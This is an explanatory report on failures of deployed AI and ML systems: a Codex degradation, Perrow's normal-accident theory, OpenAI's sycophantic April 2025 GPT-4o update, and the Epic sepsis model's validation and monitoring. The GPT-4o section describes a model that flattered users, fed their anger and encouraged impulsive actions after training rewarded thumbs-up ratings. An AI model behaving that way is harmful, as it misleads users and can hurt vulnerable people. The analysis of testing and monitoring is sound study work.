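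In May 2026, users complained that GPT-5.5 had become worse in Codex. Thibault Sottiaux, the head of Codex (the "Tibo" of the earlier report), wrote on 15 May that the team had nothing conclusive and that "systems are healthy". OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), praised the team for taking such reports seriously even when it turned out that users had got used to the model and wanted more. This time there was a fault, and *GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7* (Editor J) quotes Sottiaux's announcement the next day that the team had fixed two issues, which could explain about 48 hours of degradation. The status log in Pingoru's *GPT5.5 Performance Degradation* (2026) shows just over eight hours between the notice of an investigation and the repair. OpenAI published no formal postmortem, so outsiders can't learn what the issues were or why the company's indicators had looked healthy.

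One user tried to check the May complaints by running the same 21 programming tasks twice. *A brief investigation into the GPT-5.5 regression claims* reports that the model solved 19 on 5 May and 18 on 18 May. The second run came after the repair, so it could not have measured the fault. With so few tasks, a comparison of two independent runs would reliably detect a drop from a success rate of about 90% only if the rate fell to about 55%.

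Similar notices have continued. IsDown's *Unexpected GPT-5.6 Terra responses* (2026) reports that the model returned incomplete or malformed responses to some customers for about eleven hours in August 2026. On 27 October, OpenAI opened an incident titled *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026). Failures that return errors usually end much sooner. Requests to Claude Fable 5.2 began to return errors on 27 November, and Anthropic's *Degraded performance for Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) records a fix six minutes after the first notice.

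### Perrow's theory of normal accidents

The American sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems are bound to produce failures that their operators cannot follow. His starting point was the 1979 partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear power plant in Pennsylvania. According to his *Accidents, Normal*, four small failures coincided. Three had happened before, the fourth was in a newly installed safety device, and the staff could easily have handled any of them separately. Together they produced instrument readings that were correct but misleading. The operators followed their training and made matters worse, until somebody who arrived about two hours later saw what was happening.

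Two properties make a system prone to what Perrow calls normal accidents. The first is interactive complexity, which means that parts can affect one another in ways nobody planned. The second is tight coupling, which means that processes run fast, in a fixed order and with little slack, so a disturbance spreads before anyone can isolate it. In *Normal Accidents* (1999, first published 1984), Perrow writes that the interactions are usually "incomprehensible for some critical period of time", partly because people cannot see them and partly because they do not believe what they see. He calls these accidents normal because they are inherent in the system, though they may be rare. He distinguishes them from the much more common component failures, in which one part breaks and the consequences are easy to follow.

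The compiler fault is close to a textbook case of interactive complexity. A safeguard hid a bug, a correct repair made the safeguard look unnecessary, and removing it exposed the bug. Nobody did anything obviously foolish. The deletion bug was an ordinary programming error, but two experiments unrelated to it hid it. The corruption fault looks like a simple component failure, a wrong setting that engineers found and undid in about a week. *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026) argues that people underestimate interactive complexity in AI because they treat a large model as a single component, when it combines a vast number of parts, inputs and human choices. In both of Anthropic's episodes, the name "Claude" covered several models, three makes of chip and much ordinary software.

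Perrow's theory fits Claude's failures badly on coupling. The failures did not cascade from one user to the next. The routing fault stayed small for more than three weeks, until somebody changed the load balancing. Engineers could undo each change without shutting anything down, and users could repeat a request or try another model. Perrow's chart includes systems that are complex but loosely coupled, such as universities. Such systems can be hard to understand, but there is usually time to recover, which is roughly what happened here.

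Customers can, however, introduce the coupling themselves. *When AI Fails, What's Next?* (2026) argues that AI systems built into an organisation's workflow have both of Perrow's properties, since an output can pass quickly through automated steps into decisions that are hard to reverse. A programmer watching Claude Code can stop it when it loses track of the task, but a company that lets it run overnight, with each task building on the one before, may not find the damage until several tasks later. Whether a fault is a nuisance or an accident can therefore depend on how the customer uses the model, and Anthropic cannot tell which it is from its own servers.

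Perrow's claim that such accidents are inevitable is harder to test, because a single failure never shows that nobody could have prevented it. Its main rival, high reliability theory, draws on organisations that run hazardous systems for long periods without serious accidents, through constant training, redundancy and attention to small deviations. *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021) describes an attempt to reconcile the two through "practical drift", the slow separation of daily practice from written procedure, which an organisation must keep resisting to stay reliable. Anthropic's staff had drifted similarly when they tested new features on a version of Claude Code that customers did not have.

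Perrow argued that systems which could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas should be abandoned, scaled back sharply, or completely redesigned so that their parts interact more simply and are more loosely coupled. Codex poses no such danger, but OpenAI simplified it in a similar way as part of its investigation. The Codex team removed more than 60 feature flags, switches that turn pieces of software on or off for particular users, and planned to remove 80 more. Sixty independent switches allow about a billion billion combinations. A company could plausibly test all 1,770 pairs of switches, but there are 34,220 possible triples.

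## The GPT-4o update that flattered its users, 2025

Anthropic's staff learned of Claude's degraded answers from users. OpenAI had a warning before it released its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because some of its own testers felt that the new version's behaviour was slightly off. The trial results were good, so the company released it anyway, but withdrew it within days for sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users or praise them when they need correction or criticism.

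According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), a postmortem dated 2 May, the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and ended the next day. Staff then spent two days watching early usage and feedback. By Sunday they saw that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night they changed the system prompt to limit the harm. On Monday 28 April they began fully restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

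The new version also endorsed users' doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the episode, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The behaviour was a failure in the strict sense, because the Model Spec, OpenAI's published description of how its models should behave, discourages sycophancy.

The rollback removed only part of the problem. For *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. They report that OpenAI went back to a version from late March, which was also sycophantic. Altman wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had this fault, but an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A rollback removes only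 the faults that the earlier version lacks. Testing a new version against its predecessor likewise misses any fault they share.

Altman and other leaders had already received puzzling e-mails in March from people who felt that ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were searching conversations for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not for psychological distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, three of whom died. Those cases cannot be attributed to the April update, which was in use for less than a week.

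### How training came to favour flattery

OpenAI adjusts its models partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The signals include correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour.

The April update combined several changes, including some meant to make better use of feedback, memory and recent data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

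An invented example shows how harmless changes can add up in this way. Suppose the primary signal scores a frank answer 0.80 and a flattering one 0.70, while users' ratings score them 0.60 and 0.85. If the ratings have weight w, an answer's total reward is (1 − w) × primary score + w × rating.

| Weight of users' ratings | Frank answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 10% | 0.780 | 0.715 |
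| 20% | 0.760 | 0.730 |
| 30% | 0.740 | 0.745 |

Suppose three changes each shift ten percentage points of weight towards the ratings. Each would pass if engineers tested it alone, because the frank answer still scores higher when the ratings have 10% of the weight. With all three in place, the flattering answer scores slightly higher, and because training rewards it repeatedly, that small lead can produce a large change in behaviour. The remedy is to test the changes together, but when OpenAI tested the combined model, it did not test for sycophancy.

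### An indicator that the failure improves

Before release, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and ran safety tests that mostly concerned malicious users. Experts also tried the model by hand, in what the company called "vibe checks". Finally, in an A/B test, OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those of other users.

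None of OpenAI's release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI was researching related matters such as emotional reliance, but had not made that research part of its release process. Anthropic had developed a sycophancy test in 2022, so the blindness was incidental in Bajaj's terms.

The A/B test measured approval, which flattery tends to raise. An alarm like the one worked out for Claude compares two groups of 43,000 answers and goes off if the new version gets significantly more thumbs-down ratings. A harmless update would set it off about 2.5% of the time, but a flattering update that cut thumbs-down ratings from 1% to 0.8% would set it off only about once in five million trials. A larger trial would only make the company more confident in the bad update.

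An indicator is no use for detecting a failure that improves it. Someone might notice that approval had risen suspiciously fast, but they could not tell from the figure alone whether the model had improved or was flattering its users. OpenAI made the problem worse by using thumbs ratings both as a reward in training and as a measure in the trial. A model that has learned to earn thumbs-ups will do well in a trial that counts them, whatever the quality of its answers.

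Return rates had a similar weakness as a measure. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that people in the trial preferred the new version and were more likely to return to it daily. Yet when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 ChatGPT users for a month, those with the worst mental and social outcomes were on average the heaviest users. Loneliness may cause heavy use rather than result from it, but either way a high return rate is poor evidence that the product benefits people.

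Later experiments suggest that more flattery does not always bring more approval. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave one model different instructions and tested how often it stayed accurate when a simulated user kept pushing a wrong answer. Accuracy was 82% when the model was told to put accuracy before agreement, 60% with no special instructions and 9% when it was told to put agreement first. About 400 people then used these versions, and a milder sycophantic one, to discuss policy in one study or improve e-mails in another. They rated the most accurate version as less respectful and less satisfying than the others. They did not rate the sycophantic versions significantly above the default, so their approval did not distinguish the 60% version from the 9% one. However, each study had only roughly 50 people per version and could have missed a modest difference.

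In its first statement, OpenAI promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of users' ratings of Claude, suggests that this would help with some harms and not others. Conversations that could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions received a higher share of thumbs-ups than average. The share was well below average when values or actions had actually been distorted, perhaps because people regretted what they had done. But people who have come to believe something false have no reason to rate the conversation poorly, and the share stayed above average when beliefs had been distorted.

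A company therefore needs a second measurement, one whose score drops when the model flatters users. It can ask the model a factual question while suggesting a wrong answer, or submit the same essay twice, once as the user's own work and once as a stranger's. It can also describe a quarrel from each side. If the model's answers call the person asking blameless both times, the model is probably favouring whoever asks, and the tester need not decide who was right.

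The public recognised the flattery almost at once. When a user jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential. Scale probably explains part of the difference from the trial. If one user in 10,000 complains, a trial with 100,000 people produces ten complaints and a service with 500 million produces 50,000. People could also share their conversations, and flattery is easier to recognise when the bad idea being praised is someone else's.

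### Whether the testers' warning should have stopped the release

The two accounts of the warning differ. OpenAI says that its testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone found the new version too eager to keep the conversation going and to validate the user, and that three employees recalled the team setting up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts may be accurate if the discussion never reached the formal review. But if the employees are right, the warning was much more specific than a feeling that something was off.

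OpenAI had reasonable grounds for trusting the numbers over the testers' unease. The testers were few, and people who know the old version well may find any change of tone strange. ChatGPT exists for its users, and the users in the trial liked the update. If one person's unease could stop a release, the most cautious tester would control releases. OpenAI also had little record to judge the testers by, since it had made only five major updates to GPT-4o in a year. Outsiders do not know how often testers had felt uneasy about versions that turned out well.

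The case against is that users' approval in the A/B test, however many took part, was no reason to discount the testers' unease about this update. Suppose that 5% of updates make a model seriously sycophantic, and that testers feel uneasy about 60% of those and 15% of the rest. Their unease then raises the probability of sycophancy from 5% to about 17%. If 90% of sycophantic updates and 80% of the others do well in the A/B test, a good result raises the probability slightly further, to about 19%.

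At 19%, the update is still probably sound, and a delay is worthwhile only if releasing a sycophantic model would do more than about five times as much harm as the delay. OpenAI described its choice as whether to withhold the update because of subjective impressions, but it could also have investigated them. In perhaps a day, staff could have given both versions the same 20 bad business plans and asked people who had not written the plans which reply was more flattering. If the new version was more flattering in 80% of cases, flagging it if it was judged so on at least 15 of the 20 plans would have caught the problem about 80% of the time, with a false alarm rate of 2%.

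In a commentary with the same title as OpenAI's postmortem, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, Willison (2025) considered the company's biggest mistake to be letting the tests and trial overrule the vibe checks. OpenAI also called the launch the wrong decision. The episode does not fit well with the thesis that failures last because organisations keep evidence from people able to act on it. The decision-makers had the evidence but gave it too little weight, and they acted within three days once users complained. The March version fits better, because it remained the default after the company knew it was sycophantic.

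### Launch rules and sycophancy tests since then

OpenAI announced rules in May 2025 that allow problems with hallucination, deception, reliability or personality to block a launch. The company committed to blocking releases on the basis of indirect measurements or qualitative evidence, even when A/B test results look good. It also planned to have volunteers test some updates before release, and promised to announce even subtle updates and their known limitations. OpenAI did not specify in its postmortem who may block a launch or how strong the evidence must be, so outsiders cannot tell whether the rules would have stopped the April update.

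By August 2025, OpenAI was measuring sycophancy. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the standard GPT-5 model on fixed prompts resembling real traffic (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic answers fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones. But OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, and the card does not specify whether a different grader did the testing. If the same grader did both, the model could have learned to avoid only the kinds of flattery it recognises.

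A company can measure a rise in sycophancy and still release the model, as xAI did with Grok 4.1. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that Grok 4 adopted users' wrong suggestions 7% of the time, while Grok 4.1 did so 19% or 23% of the time, depending on whether it reasoned before answering. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that users preferred the new model to its predecessor about 65% of the time in blind comparisons on live traffic. Approval and sycophancy had risen together, as at OpenAI, but this time the developer had figures for both.

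A low score may also reflect a narrow test. xAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* reports a sycophancy rate of 0.04%, but it counts only cases in which the model abandons a correct answer for a user's wrong one. This measure would miss excessive praise for a business idea such as a soggy cereal cafe. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) used a broader definition on about 38,000 real conversations and found sycophancy in 9% of them. The rate was 25% in conversations about relationships and 38% in those about spirituality. The average alone would have hidden these partial failures. Anthropic then trained its next models on simulated relationship conversations, and Opus 4.7 had half the sycophancy rate of Opus 4.6 on relationship guidance. The company acknowledges that it cannot attribute the improvement to that training, and it used a Claude model to do the grading.

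Lowering a model's sycophancy score risks making the model needlessly discouraging. In June 2026 Anthropic reported markedly less sycophancy in Sonnet 5 than in Sonnet 4.6, with a caveat about "wet blanket" responses. An overly negative model would still get an excellent sycophancy score, so a company has to measure discouragement separately.

Test results can also depend on whether the model is reached through its API or its consumer app. Klem and Peters (2026), in *Social sycophancy differs across access modes of large language models*, cite a review of 113 sycophancy studies, 96% of which tested models mainly through APIs. They gave four models the same prompts both ways and found the apps generally more sycophantic. In the most extreme case, the odds of sycophancy were 7.6 times as high in the app, which would turn a rate of 30% into 76%. DeepSeek was an exception on one measure, siding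 with both parties to a quarrel in 43% of cases in the app and 82% through the API. A developer therefore has to test the product people will use, including its system prompt and memory.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on ChatGPT's new default models, lists tests of emotional reliance and mental health but does not name one for sycophancy. In August 2026, OpenAI's tests again conflicted with a live trial. In deliberately difficult simulated conversations about self-harm, the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules rose from 3.3% with the previous model to 9.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol. The live trial showed no increase in undesirable responses, and OpenAI released the model and promised to investigate the discrepancy.

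This trial was better evidence than the one in 2025 because it counted bad responses instead of measuring users' approval. But such responses are rare in ordinary use. If they occurred in one conversation in 100,000 and became three times as common, detecting the change would take roughly 800,000 conversations in each group. OpenAI does not report the size of its trial. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra, released a month later, did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in simulated conversations about self-harm, mental health and emotional reliance.

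## A sepsis warning model in American hospitals

Anthropic and OpenAI run the models they build, so each can compare its changes with its users' complaints. Most American hospitals that use predictive software get it from a vendor that doesn't treat their patients. The best-known example is the Epic Sepsis Model, released in 2018 by Epic Systems, which sells medical-records software. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) calls it perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care.

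Sepsis is an extreme response to infection that damages the patient's organs, and it contributes to about one in three hospital deaths in the United States. Prompt antibiotics and fluids save lives, but the early symptoms are vague. Epic designed the model to flag patients before the illness becomes obvious. The original version is a logistic regression, a formula that weights many items in the patient's record, such as vital signs, laboratory results and medication, and turns the total into a score from 0 to 100. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes and alerts staff when it reaches a threshold the hospital chose.

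### How the model spread and who knew what

By 2021, 56% of American hospitals and health systems used Epic's software, according to the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*. The sepsis model came as part of Epic's records system. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports that Epic counted 170 customers for the model, representing hundreds of hospitals.

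Hospitals still tend to use models from their records vendor. Chang, Owusu-Mensah and colleagues (2025), in *Hospital Trends in the Use, Evaluation, and Governance of Predictive AI, 2023-2024*, report that 80% of the hospitals with predictive AI did so. Among customers of the leading vendor, 90% had predictive AI, compared with 50% of other hospitals.

Epic knew how it had built the model and how accurate it had been on the data Epic used, which came from 405,000 patient encounters, according to Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. Epic denied that the model was secret, since administrators at customer hospitals could see the full formula and find accuracy figures on a website for customers. But the formula doesn't show how well the model works on a particular hospital's patients. Finding that out requires comparing the model's scores with patients'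 outcomes, and each hospital already had both in its records.

### The 2021 validation

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) reports that comparison for 38,455 hospitalisations of 27,697 adults at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system, between December 2018 and October 2019. The main measure was the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect model gives 1. Epic's documents reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83, and the Michigan study found 0.63.

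Out of every 1,000 hospitalisations, 66 involved sepsis. The model raised alerts in 181, correctly in 22 and falsely in 159, and missed the other 44 sepsis cases. Staff would have had to assess about eight patients with alerts to find one case. The same number of alerts assigned at random would have found about 12 cases, so the model did only somewhat better than chance. Overall accuracy would have been a useless indicator, because the model classified 80% of hospitalisations correctly, while software that never raised an alert would have got 93% right.

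Epic replied that the researchers had used a low threshold, suitable for a rapid-response team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and had skipped the tuning needed before real use. The threshold was a score of 6, which Michigan Medicine's operations committee had chosen from Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms but more missed patients. It could not have raised the AUC, which compares patients' scores without using a threshold.

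Epic had a better point about the 183 patients with sepsis whom the model flagged and who did not get antibiotics in time. It said that in real use the model would probably have identified these patients when staff might have missed them. But the model raised 6,971 alerts in all, or 38 for each of these patients.

The gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came largely from different definitions of sepsis. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, explained that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the onset from when a clinician intervened. Singh did not think Epic's analysis was wrong on its own terms. Cull and colleagues, in another hospital study that used diagnosis codes, found an AUC of 0.83, which Dutta and colleagues cite alongside the Michigan result.

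Michigan Medicine's blindness to the discrepancy was incidental in Bajaj's terms, because the health system could have noticed it in two weeks without a ten-month study. It had about eight sepsis cases a day and would have collected 100 in that time. With 100 cases, the 95% confidence interval around an AUC of 0.63 runs from about 0.57 to 0.69, which excludes even the lowest figure Epic had given.

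This counts partly against the thesis that organisations keep the evidence from people able to act on it, because the hospital needed a measurement that nobody on the wards could make alone. Clinicians saw plenty of false alarms, but any cautious warning system produces those, and they could not have judged from a few dozen alerts whether the model was cautious or poor. Patients the model missed were even harder to notice, and staff had little reason to report a warning that never appeared, either to their own hospital or to the federal database of medical-device injuries.

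Later studies found similar weaknesses at other hospitals, though not at all of them. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where there was more sepsis, more cancer and more patients with several illnesses. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) found that in two county emergency departments the model caught 14.7% of cases, with a median warning time of zero minutes. TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* describes a review of 22 studies of Epic's predictive tools, in which the sepsis model's average AUC was 0.65.

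### Scores that follow the doctor's suspicion

A doctor who suspects sepsis orders blood cultures, a lactate test, fluids or antibiotics. These orders go into the patient's record, and the original model used antibiotics as an input. Its score could therefore rise because a doctor had already recognised the illness. Researchers call it label leakage when a model's inputs contain information about the outcome it is meant to predict.

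Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues measured the effect in 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis, in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024). They computed the model's accuracy three times, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Alerts that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole hospital stay | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
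| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before any order suggesting that clinicians suspected sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In the last row, the share of correct alerts is about the same as the share of all patients who had sepsis, so the hospital could have done about as well by choosing patients at random. That row covers the only period in which clinicians could have learned something new from a warning. This period matters because in 85% of sepsis cases the first such order came before the patient met the formal criteria.

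Leakage explains only part of the fall, because any model has less data to work with early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, but ignored clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they discarded the scores that came after clinicians had acted. Epic's model lost 0.15, which is 0.06 more than the comparison model lost. This suggests that dependence on clinicians' actions accounts for roughly 0.06 of the loss.

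The method of counting probably makes the model look too good over the whole stay and too bad before treatment. Each hospitalisation received its highest score from the period counted, so a longer period gave more chances of a high score. Over the whole stay, patients with sepsis had the longer periods, with a median of 268 hours against 86 for the others. Before treatment, they usually had only hours of scores, because doctors suspected sepsis quickly, while many other patients had days. The model may therefore have been slightly better than chance before treatment, when it could help, but the evidence does not suggest that it was good.

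A hospital that carefully checked the model over whole stays would have got a score of 0.87 and concluded that Epic had understated the model's performance. The check would have missed the failure even though it used real patients, real outcomes and a standard measure.

Clinicians' actions can also affect whether a patient is recorded as having sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, a widely used research definition, a patient has sepsis only if organ dysfunction occurs around the time of a suspected infection. Researchers usually infer the suspicion from orders for cultures and antibiotics. If the model and the doctors both miss a patient with sepsis, nobody places those orders, and the lack of an alert counts as correct. Conversely, an alert may prompt a doctor to order cultures and antibiotics for a patient whose organs are failing for another reason, and the alert then counts as correct because the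 patient is recorded as having sepsis.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

A correct warning can also look wrong if it leads doctors to prevent the sepsis it predicted. Suppose the model flags 100 patients, 30 of whom would develop sepsis without early treatment. If the alerts lead doctors to treat all 30 and the treatment prevents sepsis in half of them, only 15 develop it, and the measured share of correct alerts falls from 30% to 15%. If treatment prevents it in 24, the share falls to 6%. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that this bias grows as a model does more to improve patients' health. A hospital that switched off any model whose measured accuracy had fallen might therefore switch off its most useful one.

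This bias and the contamination of outcomes have opposite effects on the share of alerts recorded as correct. In the example with 15 remaining cases, suppose alerts also led doctors to order cultures and antibiotics for 15 patients who had organ failure but no infection. The database would show 30 correct alerts out of 100, the same as before deployment, even though half of the recorded cases were not sepsis and half of the real ones had been prevented.

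Withholding alerts for a random group of patients would separate the effects, because the model cannot affect patients' treatment if nobody sees their scores. But this is ethically difficult, since those patients may get worse care once doctors rely on the alerts. At the rates found in Michigan, a hospital with 40,000 admissions a year that withheld alerts from 2% of them would have 145 suppressed alerts to study. If 12% of those alerts were correct, the hospital could estimate that share to within about five percentage points. About 18 patients with sepsis would go without an alert, and clinicians would fail to treat about four of them in time.

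A silent trial before launch avoids much of this problem. The hospital runs the model on current patients and stores the scores without showing them to anyone, so they cannot affect treatment. The outcomes still depend on what clinicians noticed for themselves. A silent trial also cannot measure the model's accuracy two years later, when doctors have changed their habits because of the model.

### The revised model

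Epic released a second version in 2022. It uses many small decision trees instead of a single weighted sum, and each hospital system can train it on its own past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that already used it, while the old version ran in the background. The new version did better at all four, with AUCs from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients.

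| Revised model | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC before onset of sepsis | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| AUC before clinicians' suspicion | 0.80 | 0.82 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Threshold that catches 60% of cases | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Correct alerts at that threshold | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

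The second row is the most encouraging, because the AUC hardly falls when the test uses only scores from before the first sign that clinicians suspected sepsis. The third row shows why hospitals cannot copy one another's thresholds. A threshold of 37 catches 60% of cases at Emory, but Michigan needs one as low as 14 to catch the same share.

The 60% figure should be read with the last row. The researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because the model gives no reliable score in that hour without one. These patients made up 30% of cases at Michigan, so the model gave advance warning in 60% of the remaining 70%, or 42% of all cases. Many of the excluded patients probably arrived too ill for any prediction to help, but a hospital planning its staffing should use the 42% figure.

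Dutta and colleagues ran a silent trial of the revised model on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a health system in the north-eastern United States. They compared three official definitions of sepsis. In the same patients, the sepsis rate was 1.2%, 2.0% or 2.9% and the model's AUC was 0.94, 0.85 or 0.89, depending on the definition. Whether a patient counts as having sepsis therefore depends partly on the definition chosen, so two hospitals using different definitions can report different accuracy for a model that works equally well in both.

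The two studies disagree about one sign of suspicion, the first lactate order. When Wong, Currey and colleagues stopped counting at that order, the AUC fell by at most 0.02. When Dutta and colleagues did so, it fell from 0.89 to 0.75 under the Sepsis-3 definition. But a measure of precision also rose, which suggests that the patients behind the 0.75 figure included a larger share of sepsis cases. If so, the 0.89 and 0.75 come from different populations, and the fall is weak evidence of leakage.

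False alarms remain common. In the study by Dutta and colleagues, a threshold that caught 82% of sepsis cases would have required assessing nearly nine patients for each case found. Better predictions also do not prove that patients benefit. Cull and colleagues found 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts from the original model, but they compared periods before and after the change and relied on billing codes. A hospital that looks harder for sepsis finds milder cases, which lowers the death rate among sepsis patients even if no more patients survive.

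By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the revised model, and more than 100 still used the original. Four years after the Michigan study, the public evidence had not been enough to make the remaining organisations switch. This fits the thesis about organisations better than the initial failure does, but it has innocent explanations. Training the revised model locally takes work. Some hospitals may also have checked the original and been satisfied, since it still had an AUC of 0.84 at one of the four systems.

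### Monitoring when the truth is late or missing

A hospital cannot rely only on a study every few years to find problems with the model. Between studies, it has three main ways to look for them, each of which depends on an assumption that may be false.

The cheapest is a drift test on the model's inputs, which needs no outcomes. The hospital divides the values of an input into ranges and compares the share of patients in each range now, qᵢ, with the share in a reference period, pᵢ. A common summary is the population stability index:

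PSI = Σ (qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ / pᵢ).

If the share of patients with a lactate result rises from 20% to 35%, the index is 0.115. A common rule of thumb is to look more closely when the index is above 0.1 and to act when it is above 0.25. Drift tests are good at catching broken data. If a laboratory starts reporting lactate in milligrams per decilitre instead of millimoles per litre, every value becomes about nine times as large, and the test can raise an alarm the same day.

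A drift test assumes that the model was good in the reference period and will stay good while its inputs look the same. The first assumption failed at Michigan, where nothing had to change for the model to perform poorly. The second fails if patients with the same recorded signs become more likely to develop sepsis, for example because a resistant infection is spreading. The test also reacts to harmless changes. Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work in which the sepsis model separated high-risk from low-risk patients about equally well with and without Covid-19, although the number of alerts differed greatly.

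The second method estimates accuracy from the model's confidence. The risks must be calibrated, so that about 30% of patients given a 30% risk develop sepsis. The expected share of correct alerts is then the average risk among the n flagged patients, (p₁ + … + pₙ) / n. If 200 flagged patients have an average risk of 30%, the hospital can expect about 60 correct alerts before any outcomes are known. A fall in average confidence can show that the model is receiving harder cases than before.

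But if the model is overconfident, the estimate will be too. If only 12% of the flagged patients actually have sepsis, the formula still gives 30%, month after month. Epic's scores are also not probabilities. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk, so a hospital would first have to use its own past outcomes to convert scores into risks. This conversion involves most of the work of a local validation, and any contamination in those outcomes carries over into the estimate.

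In the third method, clinicians regularly grade a random sample of records. Of the three, only this one adds new evidence about who was ill, and it can detect a model that has performed poorly since its first day. The sample must include patients without alerts, because reviewing only the alerts finds false alarms but not missed cases.

Measuring missed cases with this method takes many hours of record review. At Michigan's rates, about 5.4% of the patients without an alert had sepsis. Reviewing 400 of their records would estimate that share to within about two percentage points, which would put the share of sepsis cases the model catches between 26% and 46%. At 15 minutes a record, the review would take 100 hours. It would be enough to show that the model misses most cases, but not to detect a drop in the share it catches from 40% to 33%.

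Grading assumes the reviewers can recognise sepsis from the record, which is hard if nobody ordered the relevant tests. They also cannot tell whether a patient who was treated early and stayed well would have fallen ill without that treatment. Hiding the model's alerts from reviewers at least makes them less likely to defer to it.

Evidence that monitoring tools work in practice is scarce. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production*, a November 2026 review by Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, found 78 sources that presented a monitoring approach or tool. Of these, 45 offered no formal evaluation, 24 reported tests offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated the monitoring in live use. No source covered an entire system, from incoming data to the decisions people made with its output.

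### Who checks, and who acts

According to the same review, automated tools can do much of the observing and reporting, while people still do much of the investigation and response. How well monitoring works therefore also depends on clearly assigned responsibility, a procedure for escalating problems and an organisation able to act on them. A hospital could, for example, have a written rule that if fewer than 10% of graded alerts are correct two months in a row, a named physician must decide within a week whether to change the threshold, call the vendor or turn the model off. Without such a rule, a poor result may be reported without anyone being required to act on it.

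The latest national survey suggests that most hospitals do some checking. Chang and colleagues report the following for hospitals that used predictive AI in 2024:

| Type of check | Any models | All or most models | Did not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 82% | 71% | 15% |
| Bias | 74% | 57% | 21% |
| Evaluation or monitoring after launch | 79% | 58% | 18% |

The share checking all or most models was lower in 2023, at 63% for accuracy and 44% for bias. Fierce Healthcare's *Not enough hospitals are testing their predictive AI models for accuracy, bias* gives 61% and 44% from the 2023 survey, probably because the researchers it covers also counted only hospitals that checked most of their models. Comparing that 61% with the 82% for 2024 would therefore exaggerate the improvement.

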